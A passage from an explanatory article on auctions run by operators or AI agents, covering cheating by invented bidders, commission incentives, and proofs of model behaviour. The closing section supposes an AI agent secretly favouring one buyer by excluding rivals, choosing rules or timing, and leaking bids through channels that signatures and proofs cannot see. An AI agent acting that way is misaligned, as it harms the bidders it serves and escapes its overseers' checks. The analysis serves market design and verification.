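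"Polymatroidal" in the paper's title refers to the limits on what bidders can use together. Each group of bidders has a maximum, and adding a bidder to a group raises that maximum by no more than adding the same bidder to a smaller group within it. A limit of 100 hours shared by everyone meets this condition.

They also simulated two small networks, one with 68 bidders and one with 135. The gains below are percentages of the expected total value of the services to the bidders, and the ranges cover the conditions in which bidders competed for scarce capacity.

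| What the operator does | Gain |
|---|---|
| Raises a real bid | 0.003% to 0.02% |
| Invents a bidder | 0.9% to 2.2% |

With so many bidders, the operator can raise a real bid only slightly before it overtakes the next one, and in these simulations this raised only one winner's payment. The best invented bid was just below the lowest winning bid, and it raised the payment of every winner competing for the same capacity. In both cases the same bidders still won.

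The difference would be smaller in a sale with few bidders. In the computing-time sale, raising the studio's bid from $4 to $4.90 gains $90, the same as inventing a fourth bidder. In their simulations, Lovén and colleagues also moved real bids only half as far as the order of the bids allowed, so the gain from changing real bids could be about twice as large. They tried only three invented bids in each round, so the gain they found from inventing bids is a minimum. When there was enough capacity for everyone who met the best reserve price, inventing a bidder gained almost nothing. When winners paid their own bids, neither kind of cheating gained anything.

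Signatures prevent the smaller gain but not the larger one, because the operator can also sign for a bidder it invents. Lovén and colleagues therefore require a list of participants that is fixed before the bidding and excludes anyone connected with the operator. In their simulation of an ascending auction with public messages, the checks caught every type of false message tested. Without the check against the list, the invented bidder passed the remaining checks in all 1,200 rounds.

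### Taking the payment

Each winner can compare its invoice with the calculated price, but the operator may still want that price to be high. Lovén and colleagues propose removing this motive by separating whoever runs the auction from whoever receives the winners' payments. The winners pay the owner of the machines directly or through an independent intermediary, and the operator gets a flat fee for each hour delivered. With a fee of 10 cents, the operator earns $10 from the sale of 100 hours, whether the hours cost $4 or $4.90 each.

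They prove that the operator then has nothing to gain from cheating, under four further conditions:

- The operator has no stake in the machines.
- It has no connection with any bidder.
- The bidders want more hours than are available.
- It gets no fee for hours that nobody receives.

The remedy fails if the operator gets any share of the price. With a 5 per cent commission, the invented bid of $4.90 earns the operator $4.50. Many marketplaces charge a commission, so they can't rely on this remedy.

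Separation also does little to stop an AI agent from favouring one buyer. If the agent gives the start-up's 40 hours to the studio, it still sells 100 hours and its owner still earns $10. An owner paid on commission would have lost money. With a flat fee, even a slight preference left by training could determine who gets the hours, although the owner has no connection with the studio.

The owner of the machines can cheat too, by understating how many hours she has. Suppose she has 160 hours. All three requests would fit, so nobody would be taking hours from anyone else, and under this rule nobody would pay anything. If she announces only 100 hours, she collects $400. Nobody can detect the missing 60 hours from the signed forms and the published code.

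Lovén and colleagues suggest limiting the owner's profit to the lowest she would have made at any capacity between the one she announced and a publicly known maximum. If that maximum is 160 hours, she gains nothing by announcing 100. But an owner who really has only 100 hours would also just cover her costs, and the rule works only if those costs are known.

### Are incentives and proofs both necessary?

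Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), presents a theorem that markets for AI agents need both sound incentives and cryptographic proofs. The theorem depends on an independence assumption, which the thesis defends separately. Guo also argues that standard truthful auctions fail when the bidders are language models, because the value a model puts on an item can depend on how its instructions are worded.

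The thesis measures some of the quantities this argument depends on. Guo tested how far four language models departed from rational play in 2,500 game situations, and calls the results illustrative because they will change with new model versions. Proving a model's non-linear operations, the ones that aren't simple sums and products, took 110 to 190 times the work of performing them. A proposed method for combining proofs looks more efficient when Guo counts the steps in the proof circuit, but Guo leaves timing it on real machines to future work.

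In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction experiment, one of the two models rarely bid its exact value, which gives some support to the concern about truthful bidding. The computing-time sale suggests, however, that the need for proofs depends on what the model does. Bidders can recalculate the price from the signed forms and published code without knowing how the model read their requests. To check the model's choice of who gets the 20 hours for public benefit, they would need a proof, attested hardware or a repeat run, and even then they would know only which model made the choice.

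### What the operator still decides

Suppose the bidders have signed their forms, the code has run correctly and the money has gone directly to the owner of the machines. The agent could still have favoured the studio:

- Admission: the agent leaves the start-up off the list of participants, perhaps because of a doubtful credit check. The lab gets 60 hours and the studio 40. The studio pays nothing, because it takes no hours from anyone else, and total revenue falls from $400 to $80.
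- Choice of rule: the agent sets a minimum order of 50 hours before the sale, knowing from earlier requests that the start-up never wants more than 40. The result is the same as if it had refused to admit the start-up.
- Timing: the agent holds the sale on a day when the machines are busy until morning, so the start-up's bid is only $2. Or it sends the start-up its form two minutes before the deadline. A bidder that can fill in a blank form itself is safe from the delay, but not from a badly chosen day.
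- Leaks: the agent tells the studio that both rivals have bid at least $5. The studio can then raise its own bid to $4.99 without any danger of winning, which costs the lab and the start-up another $99. If the agent sends this message outside the auction's own channel, none of the receipts, signatures or proofs will reveal it.
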